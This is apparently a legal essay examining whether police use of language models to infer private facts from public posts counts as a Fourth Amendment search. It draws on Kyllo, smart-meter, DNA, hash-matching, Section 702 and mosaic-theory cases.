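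Scalia did reject one form of this argument. The dissent had pointed out that a passerby might notice snow melting faster on a warm roof. He answered that the police might also learn how many people live in a house by watching it all year, but this would not entitle them to break in and count. He also said that no outside observer could have measured the relative heat of Kyllo's house on the night of the scan. The woman's lawyer could make a similar argument if no human reader would have deduced the pregnancy from her posts. That is possible, since models outperform ordinary people at some of these tasks, such as locating photographs. But even if only a model could have made the deduction, the police might have learned of the pregnancy without breaking into her home, by talking to her friends or watching her walk into a prenatal clinic.

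Scalia's stated purpose for the *Kyllo* rule gives more support than the rule itself to a woman whose pregnancy a model infers from her published writing. A neighbor in 1791 might have guessed that a woman was pregnant, but no official could have searched the writings of every woman in a town for hints. Judges who applied the purpose directly could ask whether the model gives the government a power over private life that it lacked then, and the model plainly does. The majority did not go that far. Scalia conceded that the *Katz* test was hard to refine for places such as cars and phone booths, but he thought a firm line was possible in *Kyllo* because the interior of the home had a long history of protection. Conclusions drawn from published text have no comparable history.

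### How common is general public use?

The fourth element, general public use, is the hardest to apply because the majority did not define it, as Pierce (2023) points out. To show how uncertain it was, Stevens pointed to the trial record. Manufacturers had made close to 1,000 units of the imager that Elliott used, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and anyone could rent one by telephone from half a dozen national companies. Stevens suggested that the Court should perhaps order a hearing on whether this amounted to general public use, but the majority thought it could "quite confidently" say that thermal imaging was not routine. Even if all those devices had been in the United States, there would have been fewer than one for every 20,000 people. Evidently 12,000 units is too few, but no one knows what number would be enough.

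The majority did not fully commit to the general public use condition either. In a footnote, Scalia said that general public use "may be a factor". He attributed the idea to *Ciraolo*, where the Court had called private and commercial flight "routine", and declined to reexamine that factor. The words "at least where" also leave room for a court to find a search when the police use a common device. A technology that passes into general use may therefore fall outside the rule, but the opinion doesn't require that result.

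There is a sensible reason to limit the rule to devices that are not in general public use. The Court said in 1952, in *On Lee v. United States*, that looking through field glasses or a telescope is not a forbidden search, and it would be strange to require a warrant before an officer put on glasses. People know that their neighbors own binoculars, so they can close their own curtains. But the condition also works against the rule's purpose. Stevens called it "somewhat perverse" because the protection would lapse as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, just when the threat to privacy is likely to grow. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit saw a "precarious circularity" in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a case about police cameras on utility poles. Once enough people adopt a technology, they come to expect its effects, and the Constitution may no longer stop the police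 from using it.

Courts have generally allowed police to use cameras under this kind of reasoning, which some state courts used before *Kyllo*. In *State v. Vogel* (1988), the South Dakota Supreme Court allowed police to photograph marijuana inside a residence from the air with a telephoto lens, partly because nobody had shown that the equipment was special or not in general use. A Wisconsin appeals court reached a similar result in *State v. Lange* (1990) for standard binoculars and generally available zoom lenses, as long as flights over the property were not rare.

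Courts have sometimes avoided deciding whether drone surveillance is a search. A township in Michigan flew a drone over a couple's property three times without a warrant to gather evidence of a zoning violation. The Institute for Justice (2024), whose lawyers represented the couple, reports that the Michigan Supreme Court let the township use the pictures in its zoning suit even if taking them violated the Fourth Amendment. The law also protects officials from many claims for damages unless earlier decisions have clearly established the right at issue. In another lawsuit, a homeowner named Meyer argued that *Kyllo* and *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog on a porch, had clearly established her right to be free from warrantless drone surveillance. According to Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance*, Judge Gilliam rejected her argument because neither case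 involved drones or other aerial surveillance. If other judges follow him, the first people to sue over a new technology will often lose, and their cases will do little to settle whether its use is a search.

*How Would Drones Piloted by A.I. Affect Our Fourth Amendment Rights?*, a student article, predicts that courts will, for now, treat AI-piloted drones as not in general public use. That seems right for a drone that chooses whom to follow, but less clearly so for an ordinary camera drone, which anyone can buy. Both kinds can also be hard to assess separately from the equipment they carry. EFF, a digital rights organization, lists more than 1,500 American law enforcement agencies as reported drone users and notes that police drones may carry thermal imagers.

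A thermal imager that attaches to a phone now costs only a few hundred dollars, and electricians and homeowners use them to find faulty wiring and drafts. Kyllo's own case would be much closer today if general public use depends on how many people own a device, but he should still win if it depends on what people usually do with it, because very few owners measure the heat coming from someone else's home. O'Connor's approach in *Riley* supports the second reading, because she did not think it was enough that a helicopter could legally be there.

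More than a billion people now use AI, roughly one person in eight worldwide. By number of users, language models are clearly in general public use. Even if the woman's lawyer managed to persuade a judge on the other three elements, the police could argue that they had only done what anyone with a chatbot could do.

The lawyer would have two good replies. One is that the police may not be using the product the public uses. A company may train its chatbot to refuse to profile strangers, while the police use a version without that restriction, connected to software that collects data from thousands of accounts at once. This argument is limited because the public can also use capable open-weight models. The other reply is that people mostly ask chatbots for things like recipes, code and help with letters, and hardly anyone runs a year of a stranger's posts through one to find out whether she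 is pregnant. On this view, a judge should ask how common that practice is, rather than how many people have a chatbot account.

### The Alaska zoom-lens case

In *State of Alaska v. John William McKelvey III* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected commercial availability as a measure altogether. In 2012, McKelvey lived in a clearing in dense woods north of Fairbanks, with a gate across his driveway and signs warning visitors away. An informant told state troopers that McKelvey had about thirty marijuana plants in five-gallon buckets and moved them into a greenhouse at night. Two troopers flew past at about 600 feet, a quarter to half a mile from the house, and photographed the property through a lens that magnified the view roughly nine times. The photographs showed buckets of unidentifiable plants in the translucent greenhouse. The troopers used the tip and the photographs to get a warrant,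 and found marijuana, methamphetamine and a loaded rifle.

The state argued that small planes are everywhere in Alaska and that anybody can buy such a lens. The court accepted that Alaskans fly a great deal, but it found no evidence that passengers regularly train powerful optics on people's yards. Passengers photograph scenery and wildlife. The judges also thought that if the police could freely use whatever is on sale, constitutional protection would shrink with every advance in technology. They added that people often adopt a technology before they understand how much privacy they will lose by using it. As an example, they cited a news story about the retailer Target, which had worked out that a teenager was pregnant before her father knew. The court wrote that few shoppers expected to see advertisements for car seats before they had told anyone about a baby.

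Another part of the reasoning would help the woman whose posts the police analyzed. The rule that officers may look at whatever is in open view rests on the assumption that people can protect themselves by taking reasonable steps, such as building a fence or closing the blinds. The Alaska Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to observation from the air because nobody can block every aerial view of a yard without giving up the use of it. People who post online are in a similar position. They can leave out the word "pregnant", but they can't know which remarks about food or travel a model could use to infer a pregnancy, and the available defenses are only partly effective, so they can avoid the risk entirely only by not posting.

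The decision rests on the Alaska Constitution, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. That constitution expressly protects privacy, and judges applying it make a "value judgment" about what a free society can accept. Alaska's court of appeals, which had also ruled for McKelvey, thought it unlikely that the flight violated the federal Fourth Amendment. Even within Alaska, the holding covers only officers who combine an aircraft with vision-enhancing technology to look at curtilage that people on the ground cannot see. Two of the five justices wanted to require a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home's surroundings, with or without a lens. The opinion's reasoning is useful for AI inference because an Alaska judge need not ask how many people use a chatbot, and could ask directly whether people would still be free enough if the police could run one on anyone they liked.

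### Wi-Fi as a sensor

The *Kyllo* test works much better when AI interprets a new kind of signal from inside a house, such as Wi-Fi. A modern router can aim its transmissions at a particular device, but it first has to learn how the signal changes along the way. It sends a known test signal, and the device measures what arrives and returns a compressed report called beamforming feedback. These reports change when a person moves nearby, because the person's body reflects and scatters the radio waves. Devices send the reports without encryption, and a laptop within range can record them using widely available software.

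In *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these reports to recognize what people were doing. They recorded eight volunteers performing 12 activities, such as squatting, jumping and walking, in two laboratories and a corridor. They also filmed the volunteers so they could label the Wi-Fi recordings and train a model on them. On recordings not used in training, the model identified the right activity 90.16% of the time, compared with 10.73% for always guessing the most common one. Accuracy fell to 86.8% when a wooden board blocked the direct path between each router and its laptop, and to about 87% in a room not included in the training data.

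These figures do not show that an officer in the street could do the same. The researchers set up both routers themselves, rearranged the antennas and placed the volunteers a few meters away, with no house wall in between. Other work comes closer to what the police would need. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an eavesdropper used beamforming feedback to detect through a wall whether a room was occupied. Naotunna, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Through-Wall Detection using Software-Defined Radio based on adaptive Principal Component Analysis*, put a router in one office and a receiver in another, about 8 meters apart with a wall between them. Without controlling the router, they could detect a person crossing the path between the two devices. Their method used conventional statistics instead of a trained model, and it detected movement but did not classify what the person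 was doing.

The signals may also reveal who is there. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) used beamforming feedback to identify individuals in a group of 197 people. James, in *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99 percent accuracy*, reports 99.5% accuracy for people walking through a room.

Suppose officers park outside the woman's house, record the feedback from her devices and use a model to learn that she is pacing her bedroom at three in the morning. Their antenna picks up radio waves that no human can perceive. The information concerns the inside of her home, and with the curtains drawn, nobody could get it at that moment without going in. The government could argue that the signals had already left the house and that she had broadcast them unencrypted, but Scalia rejected essentially the same argument about heat. The officers' need for machine learning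 to interpret the signals would not help the government either, because under *Kyllo* they conducted a search when they used the antenna to measure the signals.

The requirement that a device not be in general public use is the one element that could be hard to meet. Most homes have a router, and sensing equipment is becoming more common. According to Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 6% of current Wi-Fi devices can supply the detailed channel measurements that most older sensing systems needed, but beamforming feedback is a standard feature of recent devices. James reports that the IEEE published a standard for Wi-Fi sensing in 2025. If judges counted routers, the police could watch people through walls without a warrant, which is what the *Kyllo* majority was trying to prevent. Judges would do better to count the very few people who use a router to observe their neighbors. The same approach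 would help the woman whose posts the police fed to a language model, since hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way, although she would still have to explain what the model had sensed.

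## When drawing an inference is itself a search

A model that processes public posts doesn't sense anything, so the woman's lawyer would have to argue that the police searched her by deducing the pregnancy. The justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed sharply about deduction in *Kyllo*, because the thermal imager showed only that the roof and a wall were warm, and Elliott deduced from this that there was a lamp inside.

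### What the *Kyllo* justices said about inference

In his dissent, Stevens distinguished surveillance that gives officers direct access to a private place from "the thought processes used to draw inferences from information in the public domain". He thought it absurd to call an officer's reasoning a search, whether the officer correctly inferred that Kyllo was growing marijuana or mistakenly inferred that someone was taking a sauna. Police already drew equally indirect inferences from people's garbage, the numbers they dialed and their utility bills. Stevens accused the majority of assuming, for the first time in the Court's history, that an inference could violate the Fourth Amendment.

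Scalia rejected the "novel proposition that inference insulates a search". He replied that officers have to interpret the output of any sensor. Radar that works through a wall does not produce an "8-by-10 Kodak glossy that needs no analysis", so if the need for inference exempted a technique from the Amendment, the police could freely use the devices that Stevens wanted to restrict. Scalia also pointed to *Karo*, where the Court found a search even though agents received only a radio signal and inferred from it that the can of ether was in the house.

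The footnotes clarify that line, which read alone might suggest that an inference can be a search. Stevens wrote that the majority had misunderstood him, and that his point was only that "an inference cannot be a search". In *Karo*, he said, the illegal act was monitoring the beeper, not the agents' thinking afterward. Scalia answered that if the dissent meant only this, "we certainly agree". The search in Kyllo's case was the measurement of the heat.

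So all nine justices joined opinions accepting that an inference alone is not a search. The footnote was not necessary to decide the case, so it does not strictly bind later courts, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who challenges a model's deduction. Under Scalia's rule, police who acquire data through a search cannot defend the search by saying that they had to infer the private fact from the data.

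The Court used the rule the same way in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned phone-location records. The government argued that the records were too vague to matter because they placed Timothy Carpenter's phone only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, which could not by itself put him at a robbery. The majority quoted Scalia's line and said that investigators could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of his movements. In *Chatrie*, the government similarly argued that one stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. The Court answered that people reasonably expect to keep even single trips private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer.

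In each of these cases, the real dispute was about how the police got the input. They had measured heat from a house, monitored a beeper inside one, or obtained a phone's location from a company. None of the defendants had published this information. If anyone may read the input, as with the woman's posts, there may be no search to which Scalia's rule could apply.

Her lawyer could put more weight on why measuring the heat was a search. Heat leaving a roof is unimportant in itself, and the majority called measuring it a search because of what officers could learn from it about the home. On this reading, what someone can deduce from data helps determine whether the police may collect it freely, even if the deduction is not itself a search.

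An essay from the Cato Institute gives the example of Secure Shell, a system for encrypted communication that can send each keystroke as a separate packet of data. Investigators can get records of the packets by showing that they are relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than the one for reading the message. But people type different words with different rhythms, so a good enough algorithm might recover the words from the timing. A judge who reasoned from *Kyllo* would therefore ask what the police could learn from the records. Considering only the records themselves would let the police read a private message without a warrant. The woman's case is harder because she published her words, whereas the person using Secure Shell had encrypted them.

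### Electricity readings and the life of a household

The Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) shows how a court can protect people from an inference by regulating the data behind it. Naperville, Illinois, owns the utility that sells electricity to its residents. With help from an $11 million federal grant, it began replacing old meters, which gave one total a month, with smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes. The city kept these readings for up to three years, for a total of up to about 105,000 per home. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data. A group of residents sued the city.

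Each kind of appliance draws power in a characteristic pattern, called its load signature. An analyst compares a home's power readings over time with a library of these signatures to predict which appliances the home contains and estimate when the residents use them. From this, the analyst can infer when the residents eat, sleep and go out.

The length of the interval between meter readings affects how much someone can infer from them. Suppose a meter reports every 15 minutes and a resident runs a one-kilowatt grow light for 12 hours every day. The light adds a quarter of a kilowatt-hour to each of 48 consecutive readings, in the same pattern each day, so it is fairly easy to spot. A three-kilowatt kettle that boils for three minutes adds 0.15 kilowatt-hours to a single reading. A 600-watt appliance that runs for the full 15 minutes adds the same amount, so the analyst cannot tell from that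 reading which one ran. If the meter reported every few seconds, the kettle would appear as a short, high spike.

The court held that collecting the readings was a search. The trial judge had rejected the complaint before anyone presented evidence, so the appeals judges took the residents' account of the technology as true. The imager in *Kyllo* had shown only that something in the house was giving off a lot of heat. Meter data could reveal grow lights more reliably, and officials could analyze many homes over many years with little effort. The judges acknowledged that someone would have to infer that a resident was showering or asleep, and answered with Scalia's line from *Kyllo*. They treated the possibility of such an analysis as enough and did not ask whether anyone at the utility had run one.

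Naperville also invoked the third-party doctrine, arguing that residents had voluntarily entered a relationship with the utility. The court replied that there was no third party, because the city itself had collected the data. It added that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". People cannot reasonably be expected to give up electricity to avoid monitoring.

The general public use condition did not help the city either. The judges read it to cover technology that is both widely available and routinely used by the public, and only part of a specialized industry had adopted smart meters. *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, by the law professor Orin Kerr (2018), describes the ruling as holding that the collection is a search at least until the meters come into general public use. Smart meters have since become common in American homes,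 though hardly anyone uses one to study another household.

The residents lost anyway, because the court found the search reasonable. Searching a home without a warrant is presumed unreasonable, but the court thought Naperville had overcome that presumption. Utility employees, who had no interest in prosecuting anyone, collected the data without entering the home. City rules barred them from giving it to the police without a warrant or court order. The meters also helped the utility restore power after outages, charge less when demand was low and send fewer workers to people's homes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

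Under the decision, the city had to justify collecting the readings because someone could deduce so much from them, and part of its justification was a limit on who could analyze them. If the police wanted to combine the woman's meter readings with her posts, she would have a strong argument under this reasoning that they needed a warrant for the readings. She would not have that argument for the posts alone, since nobody had to monitor her home to get them.

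The ruling also leaves room for dispute where a private company supplies the power. The Seventh Circuit distinguished *United States v. McIntyre*, a 2011 Eighth Circuit decision, partly because the police in that case had obtained readings from conventional meters from a utility, while Naperville's residents were challenging their utility's own data collection.

### When examining something again is a new search

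The woman's lawyer could accept that the police were free to collect her posts and still argue that analyzing them was a separate search. Courts have considered this argument for blood, powder, clothing and computer files.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that blood and urine tests of railroad crews after serious accidents, conducted under federal rules, were searches. It described the chemical analysis of blood as a further invasion of privacy beyond drawing it, and noted that testing urine can reveal whether an employee is epileptic, pregnant or diabetic. The Court still allowed the tests without a warrant because they served railway safety rather than ordinary law enforcement.

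The result was different for the white powder in *Jacobsen*. Stevens, who also wrote that opinion, reasoned that Congress had made it illegal to possess cocaine privately, so a test that reveals only whether a powder is cocaine doesn't invade any privacy the law recognizes.

DNA falls between these cases, because the same cells can identify a person or reveal a medical history. In *Raynor v. State* (2014), Maryland police suspected Glenn Raynor of a rape. He came to the station for an interview and refused to give a DNA sample, but he rubbed his bare arms on the armrests of his chair. After he left, officers swabbed the chair, and the DNA matched evidence from the crime. Raynor did not dispute that the police had obtained the cells lawfully, but he argued that testing them was a search. Maryland's highest court ruled against him by four votes to three. The laboratory had examined only 13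 places in the genome that are used to identify people, and the majority thought this was no more intrusive than checking a fingerprint.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Davis* (2012), also about identification. Police had taken Davis's clothes from a hospital after he was shot, and later extracted his DNA from them to investigate a murder. The court held that Davis, who had not abandoned the clothes, kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in his DNA even though the police lawfully held them, so extracting and testing it was a search.

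Hash matching raises the same issue for computer files. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and identical files produce the same string. Investigators can therefore check a suspect's files for known child abuse images by comparing hashes, without looking at the files themselves. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that running this comparison over a whole hard drive was a search, because the software went through every file. The government had likened the process to a test for contraband, but the judge compared it to opening each of many closed containers.

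Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that a private company has matched by hash. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit let a detective open matched files without a warrant because he was only confirming what was already almost certain from the hashes. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial court and held that an agent needed a warrant to open four matched images that Google had reported without any employee viewing them. By opening them, the agent learned more than he could from the match, including exactly what the pictures showed.

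| What the police examined | Had the person left it exposed? | What the analysis could reveal | Separate search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine (*Skinner*) | No | Many medical facts | Yes |
| Powder (*Jacobsen*) | No, but a carrier had opened the package | Whether it was cocaine | No |
| Cells on a chair (*Raynor*) | Yes | Identity | No |
| Clothes from a hospital (*Davis*) | No | Identity | Yes |
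| A hard drive (*Crist*) | No | Which files matched a list | Yes |

Courts are more likely to call the analysis a search when the person has kept control of the material, and when the analysis could reveal a wide range of private facts. They are likely to find no search when the material is exposed and the analysis is narrow, as in *Raynor*. A model that processes public posts is hard to classify, because the posts are exposed but the analysis could reveal a wide range of private facts.

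*Raynor* is the best comparison for the woman, although Raynor lost. The majority relied heavily on how little the 13 places in the genome revealed. If the police had tested the same cells for an inherited disease, that reasoning would not have applied, and a court might well have found a search. She could argue that people now leave words behind as they leave skin cells, and that the police may use those words to identify a writer but not to learn about her body. The government would answer that she chose to post, whereas nobody can avoid shedding cells, and that anyone can read a post without the laboratory needed to analyze DNA.

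The comparison is less helpful against deanonymization, because a detective who links a pseudonymous account to a name could say, as Maryland did, that he has only identified someone. But he has also linked that person to everything they wrote under the pseudonym. Raynor's DNA linked him to a particular crime, not to a body of writing.

### Queries of stored intelligence data

Analysis after collection matters most when an agency already holds an enormous archive. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies and networks without a warrant for each target. According to the ACLU (2026), the program has more than 300,000 targets. The databases also include messages from Americans who write to those targets, and FBI agents can later query the databases, or search them by an American's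 name or email address.

Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, in 2011 and charged him with trying to support a terrorist organization. He pleaded guilty before the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. In *United States v. Agron Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit largely accepted the original collection but held that querying the stored messages was a separate Fourth Amendment event that had to be reasonable in its own right.

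*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, sets out the court's two main reasons. The first was that police who lawfully seize a phone or computer usually need further authority to search its contents. The second was the volume of data and the delay before anyone looked at it. An agent who overhears a crime on a lawful wiretap learns of it at the time, while an agent who queries a database chooses a person and goes back through whatever the government has stored.

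The Second Circuit sent the case back, and the trial court's ruling became public in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, the trial court held that agents need a warrant for each query about an American or other protected U.S. person unless an established exception applies. No court had held this before. The judge still denied Hasbajrami's request to exclude the evidence, applying the good-faith exception. The Second Circuit heard his second appeal on April 28, 2026, and no decision has been reported.

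The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the procedures for Section 702, has taken the opposite view and does not treat queries as separate Fourth Amendment events. It considers the program as a whole, including the rules on whom agencies may target, what they must delete and why they may run a query, and finds it reasonable. The *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* note agrees, arguing that a phone can contain records of someone's entire life, while these databases contain only communications collected for foreign intelligence. That is a fair point about how much a query reveals, but it does not fully answer the Second Circuit's concern that agents can use a query to focus on an American whom they could not have targeted directly.

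The intelligence court has also considered what software may do before anyone runs a query. In 2023, it approved National Security Agency rules under which "processing" does not count as a query. Processing includes machine-initiated actions to identify, label or organize messages. It does not include showing a person information to inspect, or producing information and then using it for an investigation without human inspection. A year later, the court approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst makes a query.

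Under that definition, a model could perhaps read every stored message and label each writer's probable religion or state of health before anyone ran a query. The agency would need to satisfy the query rules only when it retrieved the labels or acted on them. According to the note, the classified systems probably resemble search engines that use language models to match documents by meaning, so advance labeling is possible but not known to occur. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans in these programs. The rules do become less protective if software can make the sensitive deduction first and a human has to justify only looking it up.

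Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026), but collection can continue without renewal until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. In November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew the statute before the newly elected Congress took office (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

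### Dogs, filters and tools that report one fact

A model can process a vast amount of private material and give an officer only one answer. Courts have considered something similar in cases about police dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that letting a trained dog sniff luggage at an airport was not a search, since the dog's reaction disclosed only whether the bag contained narcotics. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it applied the same rule to a car during a traffic stop and distinguished *Kyllo* because a thermal imager can reveal lawful activity.

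*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, derives four conditions from these cases and applies them to algorithms:

- the tool must not intrude into a constitutionally protected area;
- it must recognize only illegal activity;
- no human may see private information until the tool's alert establishes probable cause;
- it must produce few false alarms.

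The pregnancy model fails the dog-sniff rule because pregnancy is lawful, but that does not make using the model a search. The government relies on the rule to justify examining something private, such as a closed suitcase, and it would say that it doesn't need the rule for public posts. The rule would matter more if the police wanted to run a model over everyone's private email and receive an alert only when someone had planned a murder.

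Dissenting in *Jacobsen*, Justice William Brennan imagined police using a device that could instantly detect cocaine, driving through a residential neighborhood and pointing it at every house. If learning about contraband invades no privacy, the majority's reasoning would allow this.

Jane Bambauer discusses his example in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024). A filtered dragnet, as she defines it, starts with the details of a crime and looks for a person who matches them. The police learn nothing about anyone until there is at least probable cause, and even then the filter withholds details unlikely to be relevant. Her examples include DNA matching and the automatic detection of child abuse images. She thinks such tools can protect privacy better than ordinary investigations, which often expose innocent people to questioning and physical searches.

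Bambauer worries that filtered dragnets would detect crime too well. American criminal codes are so broad and penalties so severe that near-perfect detection would let officials choose almost anyone to punish. She would therefore have courts allow filtered dragnets only if the police use them evenhandedly, and allow arrests only for conduct serious enough to deserve them. She admits that this would require a huge change in Fourth Amendment law.

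Asking a model which women are pregnant is not a filtered dragnet, because the police would start with people rather than a crime. Asking it who wrote an anonymous death threat comes closer, since the model could compare the threat with thousands of accounts and name someone only when a match was nearly certain. But it may not be able to reach that certainty. When only a few accounts have a match, even rare mistakes can outnumber the right answers, and a list of mostly wrong names does not establish probable cause.

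Errors in facial recognition, another of Bambauer's examples, have already led to wrongful arrests. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book on digital searches, begins with the case of Randal Reid. Police stopped him on a Georgia highway and arrested him for stealing purses in Louisiana. Software had matched him to a thief in surveillance footage, but he had never been to Louisiana.

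A language model's user can also change the question more easily than a dog's handler can. Bambauer remarks that a police dog, if it could talk, could reveal a great deal about a person's health, belongings and recent contacts. A language model can reveal much of that information. An officer who has permission to ask about death threats can ask about pregnancy by typing another sentence, so access controls, logs and rules have to limit what officers ask. A court that relied on the dog-sniff cases would need evidence that those controls worked.

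Courts disagree about whether the size of a search by scanning software depends on how much data the software goes through, what the filter looks for, or what comes out. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) argues that courts should look mainly at the filter setting and ask what the scan exposes to human observation, including what the output reveals by implication. He applies this approach to AI queries as well as to phone-location and keyword searches.

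Suppose the police run the pregnancy question on 10,000 accounts and the model returns 150 names. If a court counted the data the model processed, it would treat this as a search of 10,000 people's writings. Under Kerr's approach, the court would count what the officers learned, which is mainly one fact about each of 150 people, along with the much weaker implication that the others were probably not pregnant. If the officers had asked for women who were pregnant and looking for a new job, they would also get a list of names, but each name would reveal two facts. A judge would therefore need to know the question to determine what the list revealed.

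This approach is useful for inference because Kerr's focus on implied information lets a court count what the officers learned from the model's answer, even though no post stated it. But measuring a search's size does not create a privacy interest where the law recognizes none. A judge would still have to decide whether the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy in a fact that someone could deduce from her public writing.

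It may also be hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*. Before the argument, Kerr suggested in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"*, that the Supreme Court could use the case to settle how warrants apply to scans of large databases. The Court left the validity of the warrant to the lower court, but it said that officers do not reduce "the sweep of the official invasion" by picking a few hours from an all-encompassing record of someone's movements. That suggests the justices care about what the government can look up, as well as what it chooses to see.

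A test based only on human observation can also miss predictions that only machines act on. If a model flagged a woman as pregnant and another program automatically put her under closer surveillance, officers might never see the prediction. The NSA rules avoid part of this problem because they don't count a machine's "affirmative use" of information for an investigation as mere processing. Courts that adopt Kerr's approach should include a similar condition.

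### Detectives have always drawn inferences

A simple objection to regulating inference is that detectives are supposed to draw inferences. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), officers who had lawfully entered a shabby apartment noticed expensive stereo equipment and guessed that it was stolen. One of them moved a turntable to read its serial number, then telephoned headquarters and learned that someone had taken it in an armed robbery. The Supreme Court held that moving the turntable was a search. It did not object to the officer's suspicion or to the check against police records.

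Requiring a warrant for an inference could also be circular. Officers get a warrant by showing probable cause, and they show it by drawing conclusions from evidence. If they needed a warrant to draw those conclusions, they could never apply for one.

A court avoids the circularity if it regulates the running of a model rather than reasoning in general. Unlike an officer's suspicion, which has no definite beginning and which nobody can forbid, a model run starts at a particular time, on particular data, with a particular question, and the software can record all three. A magistrate could approve or refuse the run in advance, and a court could decide whether it was a search without knowing the answer it produced, as the Supreme Court requires. The officer could still read the posts and think about them.

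Deciding which software should count is harder. Detectives already sort spreadsheets, search for keywords and calculate how long a drive should take. A rule that covered all of these would slow down routine work for little benefit. A narrower rule could cover software that predicts a sensitive trait not recorded in the data, but officers would still argue about borderline cases. For example, anyone who reads the results of a keyword search for "prenatal vitamins" might infer that someone is pregnant, even though the software made no prediction.

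Another reply is that models can find patterns no detective would notice. But a rule that covered only inferences from such patterns might not protect the woman, because a careful reader could probably have deduced her pregnancy.

The number of people involved is a better reason to treat the model differently. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* distinguishes data mining that starts with a known subject from data mining that looks for a pattern among people nobody suspects. If the police study one woman's posts because they have a reason to investigate her, the model mostly saves a detective some time. If they analyze the accounts of every woman in town to answer the same question, no older practice is comparable, because no department ever had enough detectives to do this.

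## The mosaic theory: when many small facts are treated as one search

Under the mosaic theory, many acts of observation can together be a search even if none of them is a search alone. The theory fits better than the *Kyllo* rule in the case of the woman whose posts the police fed to a language model, because it concerns what someone can learn by combining facts that are each open to view. But judges developed it in a case where police had tracked a car for four weeks, and they assessed the intrusion largely by how long the tracking had lasted.

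### An argument the government made first

The mosaic theory comes from cases in which the government was protecting its own secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but agencies have sometimes withheld items that look harmless because a hostile reader could combine them with others. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions where it had paid for research, since an observer might use them to work out who the researchers were. The Court reasoned that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to someone with a broader view. *When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) quotes a federal regulation that defined the theory as holding that "apparently harmless pieces of information" can add up to something damaging.

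The Court accepted a similar argument on behalf of private people in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for a person's rap sheet, its summary of their criminal record. The events on it were already matters of public record, but the Court held that the FBI could refuse because releasing the compilation would invade the person's privacy. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The summary would destroy what the Court called the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

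The FBI had saved its readers the work of finding and combining the records, but it had not deduced anything from them. A prediction of pregnancy adds a fact that none of the woman's posts contains, so in one way the case for protecting it is stronger. However, *Reporters Committee* interpreted a disclosure statute and did not decide what the police may compile for themselves.

### Four weeks with a GPS tracker

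The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, brought the mosaic theory into search law in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010). Police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring. As Kerr (2012) recounts in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, police got a warrant to install a GPS tracker on his Jeep in the District of Columbia within ten days, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. The government therefore had to argue that it had never needed a warrant. For 28 days, the tracker reported the car's position every seven seconds whenever it was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data.

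The government relied on *Knotts*, in which police followed a car with a beeper. Judge Douglas Ginsburg replied that *Knotts* concerned a single journey and left open the question of round-the-clock surveillance. He then gave two reasons why Jones had not exposed a month of his movements to the public.

Ginsburg's first reason was that nobody would have seen all of Jones's movements. He reasoned that exposure depends on what a reasonable person expects others to do, rather than on what they could lawfully do. He cited *Bond v. United States* (2000), where the Supreme Court held that an agent had violated the Fourth Amendment by squeezing a bus passenger's bag, because passengers expect others to handle their luggage but not to feel it for its contents. A passerby might see Jones drive to the market, but the chance that a stranger would follow him for a month was "essentially nil".

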